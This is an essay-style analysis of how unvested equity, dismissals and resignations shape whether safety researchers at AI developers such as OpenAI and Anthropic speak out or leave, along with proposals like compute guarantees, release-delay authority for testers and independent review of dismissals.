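Leike, Schulman and Coxon all left OpenAI for Anthropic, which had a stronger reputation for safety and where they could also expect high pay. Anthropic's shares then rose so much that someone who moved there in 2024 on principle could have made about as much as someone who moved for the money. The three moves suggest that these people preferred Anthropic to OpenAI, but don't show how much pay they would have given up to work there.

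### How equity can keep people quiet

Besley and Ghatak's model predicts that people hired for a mission will work less or leave when their employer abandons it. But unvested shares can keep them in the job and make them reluctant to complain.

An invented safety researcher earns $400,000 a year and could earn $500,000 elsewhere. They value the mission at another $300,000 a year, so they stay even without shares. Then the company drops an important safety commitment, and the researcher now dislikes the job enough that they would give up $200,000 a year to avoid it. The table shows what they will do if they care only about their own pay and satisfaction and speaking out carries a 30% risk of dismissal.

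| Shares vesting each year | Value of staying | Value of leaving | Decision | Expected cost of speaking out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 | $500,000 | Leave | None |
| $400,000 | $600,000 | $500,000 | Stay | $30,000 |
| $1,000,000 | $1,200,000 | $500,000 | Stay | $210,000 |

The largest grant keeps an experienced researcher at the company, and the employer may conclude that morale is fine. But the researcher has a strong financial reason to say nothing about the broken commitment. This is a particular problem with testers, because their job is to report things managers may not want to hear.

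OpenAI's old exit agreements are the clearest case of a developer using equity to discourage criticism. Vesting may also affect when people resign. Axios points out that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly at Google, did so after years of work, when their shares had presumably vested. That would fit the prediction that resignations rise after vesting, but it involves only a few people, and whether their shares had vested is a guess.

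Shares also don't seem to silence everyone. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly said that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk of human extinction at 70% unless governments regulate more strongly or developers agree to slow down. Both kept working for their companies while saying this. But joining many colleagues in a warning about the whole industry is probably safer than accusing one's own manager of ignoring a particular fault.

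On 11 September Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. The company dismissed him 20 days later. Even if the post and the dismissal were unrelated, his colleagues may now be less sure they can safely post something similar.

### Whether to leave or stay

A week after the dismissals, Yoshua Bengio (2026) published an open letter urging AI company employees who prioritise safety to leave. Bengio, whose research helped create the methods behind today's AI models, admits that he used to play down the dangers because he needed to believe his work was harmless to keep doing the work he loved. An employee with millions of dollars in unvested shares has an even stronger incentive to believe that staying does some good.

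Bengio repeated the advice after Anthropic's stock market listing made many of its employees rich. In CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers*, he says that researchers who care about humanity and democracy should reconsider what they are doing. He also helps lead LawZero, a non-profit trying to build safer AI, which might want to hire some of the people who take his advice.

The best argument for staying is that employees can change what a company does. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), OpenAI researchers and other employees say they helped push the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI backed an Illinois transparency bill and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. Its president, Greg Brockman, also dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers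 had openly criticised.

It is hard to tell how much of this the researchers caused. OpenAI says its policies depend mainly on how fast its technology is advancing, and Curi's sources say executives were also responding to a political backlash. The researchers' influence comes partly from the company's fear of losing them. That fear may protect testers less than it protects the scientists who make models more capable, because a manager who wants to release a model quickly may be relieved when a troublesome tester resigns.

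The value of staying also depends on who would take over the job. In the earlier example, replacing a careful team with a careless one raises the share of models with an undetected fault from 10% to 40%. If the replacement is equally careful, or if managers ignore the findings, the departure makes no difference to safety.

In his resignation thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* prints in Turkish, Coxon gives a broader reason why many people at Anthropic stay. He writes that they understand the risks but expect nobody else to act responsibly, so they think they must build the technology themselves. He considers this an arrogant gamble. Another weakness is that the argument could justify staying whatever the company does. Before more shares vest and make the decision harder, someone who relies on it would do well to write down what would make them leave.

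Leaving can also have influence. Coxon's post drew more than 115 million views, and afterwards Dario Amodei and Altman both endorsed "pacing", or slowing the most advanced research so that safety work can catch up. But Coxon also told reporters that METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had shocked him. METR had needed help from people inside OpenAI, including Korbak, to produce the report, so employees who stayed helped provide the evidence that led Coxon to leave.

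Further resignations may attract less attention. Robinson opened his own essay by admitting that such announcements had become "something of a cliché".

### What could keep them besides pay

Judging by these complaints, an employer could offer several things instead of more money, but it is uncertain whether any of them would have kept the people who left. Benton and Coxon objected to the race between developers, which no single employer can end.

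Computing power is the easiest offer to check, because a safety team can measure how much it receives each week and notice a broken promise. A developer that can reliably spare 5% of its computing power would do better to promise that than to promise 20% and fail to deliver. Unlike a bonus, extra computing power also directly improves the work, because the team can run more tests.

Robinson complained about pace, and giving testers authority over releases would address that more directly. At present, testers only advise the executives who make the decisions. A developer could let its testing team postpone a launch by up to two weeks, without permission, to finish an investigation. The team would then have more reason to pursue a worrying result near a deadline. However, false alarms would cost the company money, and executives might respond by hiring testers who are unlikely to use the power.

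Freedom to publish and to work with outsiders matters to many researchers. Before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper arguing that developers should preserve people's ability to read a model's reasoning. Its co-authors included leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Such work requires talking to people at rival companies, but those companies have real secrets to protect. Anthropic handles this in its work with METR by telling employees to share information with the evaluators, except in categories it considers especially likely to leak, such as model architectures.

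The three dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to clarify how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI says it strongly agrees with their recommendations. thezvi objects that OpenAI would say this whether or not it meant it, and that employees will be persuaded only if it makes a real sacrifice or shows in some other credible way that it is sincere. But he accepts that OpenAI may have legal and ethical reasons not to publish its evidence against the three.

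An independent reviewer could see that evidence in confidence. A developer could give a written reason to anyone it dismissed soon after they raised a safety concern, and let the reviewer judge it. The reviewer could also award compensation. In the example with $1 million of shares vesting each year, a researcher dismissed for speaking out would be $700,000 worse off over the next year. If the researcher could count on receiving that amount after an unjustified dismissal, speaking out would have no expected cost, and they would have no financial reason to try to get fired.
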